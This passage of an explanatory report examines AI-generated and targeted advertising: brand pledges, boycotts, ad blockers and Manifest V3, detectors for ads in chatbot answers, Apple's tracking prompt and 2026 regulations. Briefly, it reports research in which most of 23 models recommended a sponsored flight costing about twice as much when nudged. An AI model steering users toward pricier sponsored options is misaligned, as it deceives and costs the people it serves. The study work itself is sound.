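| L'Oréal | No lifelike AI-made faces, skin or bodies in public communications, though AI may help with design and color |

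These brands sell products that people wear or put on their skin. An AI-generated face doesn't show what a cream does, so a beauty company that uses one risks being ridiculed and accused of false advertising. The promises therefore address a real form of deception, and they cover the use of AI that Gallup's respondents objected to most.

The only sales figure is for Aerie. Its post announcing the promise in October 2025 got more than 44,000 likes, and sales at comparable stores rose by 18% in the last quarter of that year, according to Huxiu, which says the promise helped. But Aerie had advertised with unretouched pictures for over a decade, and a good season, new products or lower prices could have produced the same rise. To measure the promise's effect, Aerie could have shown it to shoppers in randomly chosen cities and compared sales there with sales elsewhere.

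Even so, a pledge may serve a brand better than silence. According to BFI's summary of Conway and Boxell's research, supporters of a stance increased their spending by more than opponents cut theirs. A "no AI" promise might attract the many people who dislike AI ads and offend almost nobody, but its commercial value will shrink if most competitors do the same.

None of these promises, as Huxiu describes them, limits profiling. A brand can still photograph a real model, run a hundred real variants of the ad, and let the platform's delivery algorithm select who sees each one.

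### Ads that each person sees alone

All these cases involve famous brands and ads that large audiences could discuss. Critics of boycotts can fairly object that consumers won't be able to put the same pressure on a firm over thousands of tailored ads. If the jacket firm shows one variant to 50 commuting cyclists, they probably won't know each other. Each may also think it is an ordinary ad, since AI-made pictures often pass for human work and don't show that the viewer was profiled.

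The delivery algorithm would also tend to reduce a brand's losses from a boycott. People who have stopped buying from the brand click on fewer of its ads, so the platform will predict a lower response from them and show the ads to other people instead. Boycotters would then get the impression that the ads had stopped.

Public ad libraries partly answer the objection. Meta's lets anyone look up the ads a company is running, so a journalist can compare variants that no single viewer would see together. The lawsuit's count of more than 2,000 versions of one Alzheimer's ad shows that investigators can document a campaign of that size. But a list of ads doesn't show why a particular person saw one of them. Libraries will also be less useful if platforms assemble each ad from parts when someone views it, because there may be no finished ad to list beforehand.

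Watchdog groups can fill some of this gap by asking volunteers to share the ads they receive, as Muhammad Ali and colleagues did with 132 Facebook users. But small panels miss rare variants. If an ad reaches one user in a thousand, a random panel of 132 people has about a 12% chance of including anyone who sees it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 people. Showing that an ad mainly reaches people with gambling problems would require many more, because the watchdog group would have to know who on the panel has such a problem.

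A single bad ad can embarrass a well-known firm even if journalists never find the other variants, so the firm has a reason to check all of them. REI, for example, had to answer publicly for one ad with a distorted bicycle. Boycotts are weakest against the sellers who do the most harm, because exposure does little to a shop nobody has heard of and nothing to a scammer who can open a new account under another name the next day.

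A "no AI" pledge makes exposing a brand's use of AI more powerful, because one AI-made face in one ad variant is enough to show that the brand broke its word. But Meta automatically enrolled REI in the tool that altered its picture, so an honest brand could break its pledge without knowing. Brands that make the pledge therefore have a reason to demand that platforms leave such tools off by default, which would also help consumers who never joined a boycott.

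Consumers who object to profiling would have to boycott the platform rather than the advertiser, because the platform does the profiling. But leaving Instagram means losing touch with friends who stay. Users barely change their time on Facebook when the number of ads changes, which suggests that few would leave over ads alone. Chatbots are more vulnerable to a boycott, since most people in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey already used more than one. Someone who dislikes the ads in one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, as long as a good one without ads remains.

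## What can an ad blocker stop, and does it help its users?

An ad blocker works for one person as soon as they install it, whereas a boycott needs thousands of people to act together. Most blockers are free extensions, small programs that add a function to a web browser. They remove ads regardless of who made them or how a platform chose the viewer. The evidence about blockers therefore concerns advertising in general, and no study of their effects on users separates AI-made ads from the rest.

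### How a blocker works

When someone opens a news article, the browser fetches the text from the newspaper's server, then photographs, fonts and often an advertising company's script, each through a separate request to a particular address. The script then contacts more servers, an auction takes place, and the winning ad loads into a space on the page.

The blocker checks every request against a filter list, a shared set of rules for recognising ads. A simple rule might cover everything that comes from ads.example.com. If a request matches a rule, the blocker cancels it and the ad never reaches the computer. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024) explains that some blockers stop the advertising script from loading, while others let it load and cancel the requests it sends. The same method works on trackers, the scripts and invisible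 images that report a visit to an outside company.

Some ads arrive as part of the page, so the ad blocker has no separate request to cancel. Filter lists contain hiding rules for these ads. Each rule identifies a part of the page, such as a box whose code includes the word "sponsored", and the browser doesn't display it. Hiding an ad keeps it from distracting the reader, but the ad has still loaded, and the company that sent it may have recorded the visit.

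Filter lists need constant upkeep because sites change their addresses and page code. A rule that wrongly blocks something harmless can stay in place for weeks or months because so few people control the list, according to research that *Agentic AI* (2026) cites.

An ad blocker doesn't stop all data collection. A shop can still record what its customers look at and buy, and Meta can still record what people do on Instagram. How much tracking a blocker stops also depends on its settings. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Consumer Behavior* (Frik, Haviland and Acquisti, 2019) cites a study in which most users of the popular blocker Adblock Plus had not turned on its filter against trackers. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) tested blockers on 114 websites and found that Adblock Plus with its default settings stopped about 20 trackers per site, while four blockers running together stopped about 33. Someone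 who objects to profiling could therefore install a blocker, stop seeing ads, and wrongly conclude that the profiling had stopped too.

### What gets past it

| Where the ad appears | Why an ordinary blocker misses it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| In a phone app | A browser extension can't reach into other apps | A filter on the phone's whole connection, if the ads come from a separate ad server |
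| Joined to a video stream | The ad and the programme arrive from one server as continuous video | Software that recognises the ad and skips it |
| On a page, from the site's own address | Blocking the address would also block the article | A hiding rule, if the page's code gives the ad away |
| In a sentence of a chatbot's answer | The ad has no request or page element of its own | Software that reads the text |

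A browser extension can hide Facebook's ads even though they come from Facebook's own servers, as the 2026 Facebook experiment showed. But the extension in that experiment worked only on desktop computers. Nothing installed in a phone's browser removes ads, including scams, from Instagram's app. Blockers are therefore weakest in the apps, where many of Meta's AI-made ads run.

The format of chatbot ads will matter for the same reason. OpenAI announced labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. A hiding rule could probably remove these on the ChatGPT website, but it would not remove a product recommendation inside the answer.

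### Chrome ends support for the older blockers

In 2026 Google finished removing the type of extension that the most powerful blockers relied on. Under Google's old rules for extensions, Manifest V2, a blocker could inspect each request as it happened and decide what to do with it. According to Chrome Unboxed, a blocker under Manifest V3 instead gives the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Manifest V3 also bans extensions from downloading new program code after installation, so all code has to pass through Google's store.

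Google argues that an extension that can read every request can also steal passwords or insert its own ads, and some extensions have done so. Critics point out that Google makes its money from advertising. Google may have had both motives, and its internal reasoning is not public.

*Privacy vs. Profit* reports that the new system has a basic limit of 30,000 prewritten rules per extension, with some flexibility above that, and a limit of 330,000 for all extensions in a browser combined. Google raised the limits after makers of ad blockers complained.

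According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled the old Manifest V2 extensions for all users in July 2025, and its store removed the last of them on August 31, 2026. One of them, uBlock Origin, had at least 14 million users in June, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome’s ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility—and a tougher audience* (2026). Its developer, Raymond Hill, offers a reduced version for Chrome, uBlock Origin Lite. The full version still works in Firefox and in Brave, which now hosts the extension itself (CyberInsider, 2026). Microsoft (2026) plans to finish turning off the old extensions for consumers in Edge by the end of the year.

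EMARKETER expects millions of people to start seeing display ads as a result. They will if they don't replace their old blocker, but the best available test suggests that those who do will notice little difference. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of four blockers, including uBlock. On average, the new versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.6 more trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. Their main drawback was cosmetic. In 14 of 100 side-by-side comparisons, an empty ad space was visible only with the new version, and in two it was visible only with the old one.

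The test covered display ads on home pages, with default settings. It didn't cover video ads, where sites change their methods often, so a blocker that has to wait for a store review could fall behind. Hill's own replacement can do less than the original, so the evidence doesn't fully support Microsoft's claim that ad blockers have moved to the new system without losing any function that customers use.

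### Can software find an ad in a chatbot's answer?

An ad in the middle of generated text has no web address for a blocker to look up, so the blocker has to recognise the ad from its wording. Schmidt and colleagues were the first to try this. They collected 11,303 answers from two AI search engines and had GPT-4 insert an ad into copies of about half of them. They then trained small language models to spot the altered answers.

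In a test on a mix of topics, the better of the two trained models found 97% of the ads (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (its precision). GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, found 77% of the ads, and only 48% of its alarms were correct. A current general model would very likely do better than that 2023 version.

GPT-4's false alarms were also more reasonable than its score suggests. Three people reviewed a sample of 50, and in 26 cases the majority agreed with GPT-4 that the passage was advertising. Nobody had inserted ads in these answers, but the search engines had reproduced sales language from companies' websites. A blocker for chatbots would therefore need a rule on whether unpaid praise counts as an ad.

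The trained models had partly learned GPT-4's phrasing. GPT-4 had introduced 399 of the ads with "for those who", a phrase an advertiser could easily avoid. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors perform when advertisers try to evade them. They trained seven detectors on one set of ads, then had older and newer language models write new ads in four styles. Some of the new ads praised the product openly, and others slipped it in as one option among several.

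| Detector | Ads found, same style as in training | Subtle ads with factual claims, written by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model (ModernBERT) | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Random forest, a much simpler method | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The gap matters because a blocker should ideally run on the user's own phone or laptop, and not every phone can run the better detector. Sending each conversation to an outside company for checking instead would create a new privacy problem.

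Even the best detector would have a larger share of false alarms in ordinary use if ads were rarer than in the test, where 31% of answers contained one. Suppose that only one chatbot answer in 100 contains an ad. Of 10,000 answers, 100 would contain ads, and ModernBERT would find 99 of them. At its test false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, it would also wrongly flag about 23 clean answers, so roughly one alarm in five would be wrong. The random forest would catch 43 ads and wrongly flag about 530 clean answers, so most people would soon turn it off.

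Removing an ad is also harder than detecting one. The blocker has to find where the ad begins and ends, or it will delete useful advice or leave part of the ad behind. In subtle ads from newer models, ModernBERT marked the exact boundaries of only about 70% of the parts it was meant to find, such as the product's name and the claims about it.

All these ads were artificial, and a language model had inserted each one into a finished answer. Economists and computer scientists have proposed auctions in which advertisers instead pay to influence the model's choice of words throughout the answer. An answer written that way might contain no separate sentence to remove. Deleting an ad also can't restore what the chatbot left out. If the chatbot recommends a sponsored $90 jacket and omits an equally good one for $70, a user whose blocker removes the recommendation sees neither.

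Adding a short request to the chatbot prompt may work better. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently favored it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested requests that users could add to counter this. Across ten open-source models, the most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47. With two OpenAI models, the rate fell to zero. This method is free and needs no extension, so it also works in a phone app. But the instructions in the study only nudged the models, and a company that depended on the revenue could give firmer ones.

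### How many people block ads

About 1.1 billion people were blocking ads in late 2025, 13% more than in 2023, according to eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026). Around 629 million did so on phones and 448 million on computers. The growth came from phones in low- and middle-income countries, where people want to save data and speed up slow connections. In richer countries, the number of ad blocker users fell by 14%.

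These figures are estimates by eyeo, the company that owns Adblock Plus, which has an interest in them. It combined its own data with public sources and other firms' statistics, and counted everyone who had chosen a product that includes ad blocking. It tried to avoid counting people twice, but some of its sources don't separate phones from computers.

eyeo also runs the Acceptable Ads program, which lets some ads through. The ads have to meet standards for size, format, placement and behavior, and eyeo charges large companies for the exemption. More than 400 million people use a blocker that takes part. They can switch the exemption off, but only 4% to 6% do, depending on which of two figures in the report is right.

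The standards eyeo lists don't cover who made an ad or what data a platform used to choose its viewer. An unobtrusive, well-placed banner can meet them even if AI wrote it for one person based on that person's browsing history. This may suit people who install a blocker to avoid flashing ads, but it does little for anyone who objects to micro-targeting.

### What happened when people installed or removed a blocker

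Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, ran the most direct test of whether blockers help their users. They recruited Americans online and asked those without a blocker how much they would need to be paid to install one for four weeks, and those with a blocker how much they would need to be paid to remove it. The median answer was $20 in both groups, though some people demanded far more. Those who asked for less than $20.30 entered the experiment, and a random half of each group made the switch. In total, 370 people finished.

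People who installed an ad blocker became less likely to say they had bought things they regretted, by about a third of a standard deviation (a third of the typical spread in answers). They also reported fewer negative feelings, such as anxiety or loneliness. People who removed their blocker were less satisfied with their purchases by a similar amount, but that result was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Neither installing nor removing a blocker had a detectable effect on how much people spent.

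This is the best evidence that blockers prevent losses like that of Carla, who regretted buying her jacket after a month, but it's fairly weak. Participants knew whether they had a blocker, and those who expected it to help may have answered accordingly. The question on regret also covered purchases in physical shops. Only 71% of those assigned to install a blocker completed the study, compared with 92% of their comparison group, partly because several refused to install it. Those who stayed may have been the people who liked blockers most.

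Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Not counting exposure to ads and later use of blockers, the draft tests 12 outcomes in each of the two groups. If blockers had no effect on any of them, about one of the 24 results should still be significant at the 5% level. Three results were, including the one on regret.

Later slides from the same project, *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, repeat the findings on purchases but differ on attitudes. In the draft, people who installed a blocker came to think less well of advertising. In the slides, their views hardly changed, but people who removed a blocker came to find ads more useful. The results on attitudes evidently depend on how the researchers analyse the data, which is a reason to wait for a final version before relying on the other findings.

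### Shopping for the same things with and without ads

Frik and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment in a laboratory. They gave 212 people 40 minutes to search Google for ten kinds of product, such as headphones, a winter hat and body wash. Half had an ad blocker. Each person then had to buy one of the products they had chosen, picked at random, with their own bank card, and received $25 regardless of the price. This gave them a reason to choose carefully.

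The chosen products cost an average of $8.97 with ads and $9.33 with a blocker, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rule out an effect on price of more than about 10% in either direction. Searches took an average of 4.1 minutes per product with ads and 4.3 without. (The 2019 draft says a blocker might add as much as 76 minutes, but sessions lasted only 40, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Some weeks later, 61% of those who had seen ads were satisfied with what they had bought, compared with 59% of those who had not. The published version, *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, reaches the same conclusion.

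The average combines two kinds of ad with opposite results. People who bought from Google's picture listings, which show prices, paid $7.77 on average and found their product quickly. Those who used ordinary search results paid $9.09, and those who bought from the text ads at the top of the page paid $11.93. People chose which links to follow, so the ads may not have caused these differences, but a blocker removes the useful ads along with the expensive ones.

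The ads in this experiment were matched to the search or the page, not the person, so it provides no evidence on micro-targeting. The researchers also told people what to shop for, so an ad could change which hat they bought but couldn't make them want one. Lin and colleagues' participants went about their normal lives, and ads could tempt them into unplanned purchases. If blockers help mainly by preventing such purchases, we would expect fewer regrets in the field experiment and no effect in the laboratory. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the result on regret were a fluke.

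### Why lower spending is not by itself a loss

Todri (2021), in *The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, used a much larger dataset, which covered the browsing and purchases of 92,529 Americans between 2015 and 2018. About a tenth of them installed a blocker during that time. Todri compared the change in their spending with the change among those who did not, and estimated that a blocker reduced online spending by 1.45%. Across 615 million users worldwide, that would be $14.2 billion a year.

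The total works out to only about $23 per user. It is based on an American result but includes people in many poorer countries. The percentage is also approximate, because the people in the study bought nothing online in most weeks, and the estimate depends on how the method treats those weeks. Todri did not assign the blockers at random. Several checks support the result, but someone who decides to spend less might install a blocker as part of the same decision.

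Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures a loss to sellers, which buyers may not share. In the jacket example, Anna, Ben and Carla spend $270 in total when they see the ad. With a blocker, Anna buys nothing and misses a jacket that would have left her $30 better off. Ben finds the equally good one for $70 and saves $20. Carla buys nothing and avoids a $30 loss. Together they spend $200 less and are $20 better off. Three buyers like Anna would have spent $270 less and been $90 worse off.

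Todri's other findings suggest which buyers are more common. People who blocked ads spent about 5% less on brands they had never bought before and about 3% more on familiar brands. They therefore seem to discover fewer new products, as Anna does, and small sellers lose customers they might have won. But unfamiliar sellers also include the badly rated ones that Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found more often in ads than in search results. People who blocked ads also made 5% to 6% fewer visits to search engines and shopping sites. This drop fits better with the idea that ads prompt people to start shopping than with the idea that ads mainly save them the trouble of searching, because in that case people without ads should have searched more.

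The trial in *Advertising and the Cost of Search* should help settle this, because the researchers will also record how often people with and without a blocker order from shops they have not visited before. The researchers have not yet reported results.

Ad blocking may benefit users only modestly by sparing their attention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who had seen no ads in their Facebook feed, some for years, valued the service about as much as users who saw ads. Ads on many other websites are more intrusive, so blockers may help users more there.

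### Who else pays

A person who blocks ads can still read a website's articles but no longer helps pay for them. Suppose a website has 1,000 visitors a day, shows each one four ads, and earns half a cent per ad, or $20 a day. If 300 visitors install blockers, revenue drops to $14, and the site would have to show the other 700 nearly six ads each to get back to $20. In eyeo's report, the president of the committee that sets the Acceptable Ads standards describes the same process and adds that it pushes more people to block ads.

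A site can cut its costs instead. Todri reports that Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan found in 2018 that sites with a high share of ad-blocking visitors fell in the traffic rankings, and treats this as a sign that their content got worse. If so, people who block ads would lose some of what they gained by avoiding them, and readers who don't block ads would lose too. But a site can also fall in the rankings because another one rises, so the finding doesn't show how much the web as a whole deteriorated.

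Some sites shut out people who block ads. To detect them, a site can have the browser request a harmless file whose address looks like an ad's. If the file doesn't arrive, the visitor probably has a blocker, and the site can ask for a subscription, a login or an exemption. However, eyeo reports that people who normally block ads spend 10% to 20% less time on a page that forces banners on them. They are more willing to log in than other people (73% against 62%), but logging in identifies them to the site, so a reader who does so to avoid ads may give away more data than before.

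Blocking may also affect the prices other people pay. Opting out of targeting helps other buyers in Anderson and colleagues' model, but not in Bird and Neeman's.

Ad blockers could even benefit websites. Stylianos Despotakis and colleagues modelled competing sites and found that, under some conditions, the sites earn more by tolerating blockers than by fighting them. This can happen because people differ in how much they mind ads. Suppose 30 of a site's 100 readers would leave if they saw more than four ads, while the other 70 would put up with six. Without blockers, the site shows everyone four ads, 400 in all. If the 30 install blockers, the site can show the others six each, 420 in all. The site then earns slightly more, and the 30 readers who mind ads most see none.

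This works only if the site had been limiting its ads for the sake of the readers who now block them. A site that was already showing as many ads as its other readers would accept loses the money. The argument also holds better for advertisers if the people who block would have ignored the ads anyway. EMARKETER suggests that these people may be less inclined to buy, while eyeo says they are more inclined to buy than average. Todri's estimates fall between these views, suggesting that people who installed blockers did respond to ads, but only enough to change their spending by a percent or two. Even when the site earns more, as in the example, the 70 readers without blockers see six ads each instead of four.

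## What can laws and default settings do that individual buyers cannot?

Laws and default settings can overcome the limits of individual action because they affect millions of people at once. A buyer who boycotts a brand or installs an ad blocker still can't see why an ad reached her. Her refusal costs the advertiser almost nothing, and platforms can still guess much about her from what other people reveal.

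The remedy for hidden targeting is to disclose it, mostly to people other than the viewer. A researcher who can search all of a lender's ads and see which audiences they reached may notice that the ads go mainly to people in poor districts.

When each person has too little at stake to sue, one rule or authority has to act for everyone. In 2022 Meta settled a case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, for $725 million. Moradi and colleagues point out that this comes to only a few dollars for each person affected.

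Other people's data is harder for a buyer to control. Suppose a cyclist refuses all tracking, and a platform knows only that she belongs to a club with 100 members. If 90 other members allow tracking and 30 of them have bought rain jackets, the platform can put her chance of wanting one at about one in three. Her refusal doesn't change that estimate. It becomes unreliable only if most of the club refuses too, which a default setting can bring about. A law can also ban ads based on such estimates.

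### Apple's change of default

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies recognise the same phone. If someone looks at a jacket in a shop's app, the app can send Meta the phone's identifier and the name of the jacket. Meta matches the identifier to an Instagram account, shows that person an ad for the jacket, and later learns from the shop whether they bought it.

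Apps could once read this number unless the user found the setting that stopped them. Since April 26, 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) has required each app to get the user's permission first. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure showing that only 17% of iPhone users had opted in by March 2022. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives an industry average of 38% for early 2026, though the two figures may not count the same users.

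These rates reflect how Apple asks as well as what people want. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, reached the preliminary view that the prompt steered people towards refusing. The prompt showed a warning hand, used the word "tracking" and gave apps a sentence or two to explain their request. Apple's separate prompt for its own personalised ads steered people towards agreeing. In early 2025 the Bundeskartellamt warned that Apple might be illegally favouring its own services by treating them differently.

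Apple rejected that assessment but agreed to changes, which became binding in August 2026. In Germany, Apple will remove the hand and the word "tracking" from its prompt, and apps will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. Apple has four months from receiving the decision, until about mid-December, to make the changes. France and Italy had already fined the company €150 million and about €98.6 million over ATT.

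Neither side is fully satisfied. The German advertising federation ZAW (2026) objects that many apps will still have to ask users twice, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects the questions to become longer and more complicated. A company that sets a default for a billion phones can protect people who would never open a settings menu, but it can also word the question to suit its own business.

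### What ATT cost advertisers

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of ATT on online shops. A 2024 version of the paper describes data from more than 4,200 firms. The study compares Meta ads designed to get purchases, which rely heavily on data from other companies' apps and websites, with ads from the same advertisers designed to get clicks, which need much less of that data. After ATT, the click-through rate of the purchase ads fell by 37% relative to the click ads.

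In the jacket example, 1,000 showings bring 20 clicks and five sales. At an assumed $10 per thousand showings, each sale costs $2 in advertising. If clicks fall by 37% and the same share of clickers buy, the firm averages 3.15 sales per thousand showings, and the advertising cost of each rises to $3.17. The actual increase might be smaller, because advertisers should bid less for showings that lead to fewer sales.

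Revenue at shops that depended heavily on Meta also fell 8% to 40% behind that of less dependent shops, depending on the method, and smaller shops bore most of the loss. In an early version of the study, Aridor and his co-authors reported 26.2% fewer orders from new customers at the heavily dependent shops.

"Lower" here means lower than it would otherwise have been. If one shop grows from $1 million to $1.3 million while a similar, more exposed shop reaches only $1.1 million, the second is 15% behind even though it grew. Moradi and colleagues make this point about the estimates, and add that nobody knows whether the losing shops offered good products at fair prices. If most were like the badly rated sellers found in targeted ads, buyers may have gained from their losses, but the study has no data on that. The drop in clicks suggests that people found the ads less relevant, which is a small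 loss for those who use ads to discover products.

After Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), advertisers moved money from Meta to Google. UCLA Anderson Review explains that both companies can still record what people do on their own services, but Google has many more services, including search, YouTube and Maps. A limit on sharing data between companies therefore favors the companies that can collect the most by themselves. ATT also doesn't restrict how a company uses what people tell its own chatbot, and Meta now uses those conversations to choose ads.

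### Fewer fraud complaints

Bian and colleagues tested whether ATT benefited consumers. It applied to iPhones but not to Android phones, so it should have had more effect where a larger share of phones were iPhones. They used location data to estimate that share in each American zip code before the change, then compared complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before and after ATT. A zip code with an iPhone share ten percentage points higher than another's had 6.1% fewer complaints after ATT than the earlier pattern would predict.

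Neighborhoods with many iPhones tend to be richer, so the pandemic may have affected them differently. But complaints in neighborhoods with many iPhones and those with fewer had moved in parallel before April 2021 and began to diverge soon afterwards. The drop was concentrated in fraud that needs personal data, such as identity theft and account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. The researchers also studied the reverse case, in which Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers in 2017 before they took effect. Fraud then rose in areas served by providers with poor data practices.

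The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A 2023 version of the paper estimated it at about 3%, half the current figure. If the 6.1% held across a country where about half of all phones are iPhones, complaints would have fallen by roughly 30%, which seems like a large effect for one pop-up. Effects were smaller in a broader database kept by the FTC, where one of the four researchers works. Using losses recorded there, the team estimates that ATT saves consumers about $274 million a year. That is about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses reported for 2024, or about a dollar per American adult.

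This is the best evidence that losing privacy costs people money, but it concerns stolen and leaked data. It doesn't show that weaker targeting makes scam ads rarer or that ordinary ads became less harmful. Also, no seller could have used AI to tailor ads cheaply in 2021.

### The rules in December 2026

Most of the new rules cover either AI authorship or targeting, and hardly any cover the two together.

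| Rule | Mainly concerns | In force | Enforcement or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Targeting and ad disclosure | Fully since February 2024 | X fined €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad library |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Targeting, at the largest platforms | Since March 2024 | Meta fined €200 million in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Deception and exploitation | Since February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
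| EU AI Act, labelling | AI authorship | Since August 2, 2026; marking by older generators since December 2 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design and unfair personalisation | Still a plan | None |
| New York's synthetic performer law | AI authorship | Since June 2026 | $1,000 for a first breach, $5,000 for later ones |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deception | For decades | Cases against firms, including sellers of AI tools |
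| China's labelling measures | AI authorship | Since September 2025 | Campaigns against unlabelled content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI authorship | Since January 2026 | No fines for at least the first year |

### Europe's limits on targeting

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to target ads at users they are reasonably certain are minors. For users of any age, it bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. A platform can still show a teenager an ad for a bicycle next to a video about cycling, because that ad is based on the video rather than a profile of the teenager.

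Both bans have gaps. A platform doesn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. Financial trouble isn't on the list of sensitive data, so a lender may be able to target people who seem short of cash. A pattern of betting after midnight might count as health data, because the EU's top court has ruled that data that indirectly reveal someone's health can qualify. But an ad-delivery algorithm can act on such a pattern without anyone having identified it, which makes a breach hard to detect.

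The law also requires the largest platforms to keep a public library of ads, showing each ad's content, who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The law has already changed some behavior. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive facts. But when the delivery algorithm selects the audience, the library may list only "adults in France" as the targeting criteria, which does little to reveal exploitation.

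From late 2023, Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and accepting ads personalised with data from across its services. The Digital Markets Act requires large platforms to offer people who don't consent to having their data combined in this way an equivalent service that uses less of it. The European Commission found that a paid version didn't qualify, and fined Meta. In December 2025 it accepted Meta's plan to let users choose less personalised ads without paying, starting in January 2026.

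Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for settling the law's meaning in private with the company it regulates, without hearing from other firms. For users, the new choice is still better than the old one, since few people will pay to avoid profiling. How much better depends on how Meta words the question and which option comes first, as the history of ATT suggests.

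The planned Digital Fairness Act would cover more of the methods companies use to persuade people. In 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on manipulative website design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not bind advertisers for some time.

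### The AI Act on manipulation and labels

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among the nine practices the Act bans. The manipulation ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The exploitation ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

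The ban can apply because of an AI system's effect, even if nobody intended it, which matters because a delivery algorithm has no intentions. The man who gets betting offers at 1 a.m. could still find it hard to use the law, because he would have to show that his habit counts as one of the listed vulnerabilities, that the AI system changed what he did, and that the harm was significant. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban therefore probably covers only extreme cases, and most losses like Ben's and Carla's fall well outside it.

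Article 50 of the Act places labelling duties on two groups, one of which is companies that provide AI generators. These companies must put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timing of this duty. Systems launched since August 2, 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The delay did not cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

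The second group, the firms that use the generators, must tell people when a realistic picture, recording or video is a deepfake. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, describes this as content that looks authentic but isn't. An AI-made photograph of the jacket on a real mountain probably needs a label, but a cartoon of it doesn't. Ads published before August don't need to be labelled retroactively, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

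The duty doesn't extend to most writing. The Commission has explained that firms need not automatically label AI-made text, according to Capital's *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI*. For text, the duty mainly covers articles that inform the public about matters of public interest. If the jacket firm has AI write fifty versions of a slogan and shows each to a different group under the same real photograph, nobody has to tell viewers that AI was used. The AI Act's labeling rules therefore don't cover the cheapest form of AI tailoring.

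COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code of practice covers the marking. The last deadline passed only days ago, so it's too early to judge enforcement.

### The United States

New York's law covers "synthetic performers", AI-made figures that look like real people but aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. An advertiser who knows that an ad contains one must say so conspicuously. The law exempts audio ads and doesn't hold the publisher or platform responsible. It addresses the use of AI that Gallup's respondents disliked most. But a $1,000 penalty is small for a national brand that saves thousands of dollars on actors, so the law will probably influence such brands mainly by making them embarrassed to use synthetic performers.

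Federal law has no general rule on AI-made ads. The FTC can act against any misleading ad, whether a person or AI wrote it, and since October 2024 a rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-made ones. One of five AI cases the agency announced in September 2024 was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed reviews with no basis in the customer's experience. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency still pursues deceptive claims, but it has become less willing to hold toolmakers responsible for what customers do with their tools.

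The United States leaves the regulation of ad targeting largely to the states. Around twenty have laws that let people opt out of ads based on their activity across different companies' sites. Starting in January 2027, California will also require web browsers to include a setting that sends every site an opt-out request, so people won't have to opt out site by site. But tracking will still be allowed by default, so the setting will help far fewer people than ATT did unless browser makers turn it on themselves. Federal law gives children under 13 stronger protection. Since April 2026, companies have needed separate consent from parents before sharing a child's data with others for targeted ads.

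### China and South Korea

China's rules require AI services to add a visible label to content that could mislead people and put a hidden mark in the file. Platforms must then check uploads for the mark and label content that has it, or flag content that only seems AI-made. If a seller doesn't label an ad, the platform may therefore do it. Someone who removes the mark can still avoid the platform's label if its own detection fails.

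South Korea's AI Basic Act puts its labelling duty mainly on companies that offer AI products and services, so an advertiser who only uses them could escape it. After a wave of ads in which invented doctors and faked celebrities promoted food and medicines, the government announced in December 2025 that it would also require people who post AI-made ads to label them. It planned to make people who knowingly spread false information liable for up to five times the loss. Combining the two measures makes sense because a dishonest seller has little reason to obey a labelling rule alone.

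### The economic case for limiting targeted ads

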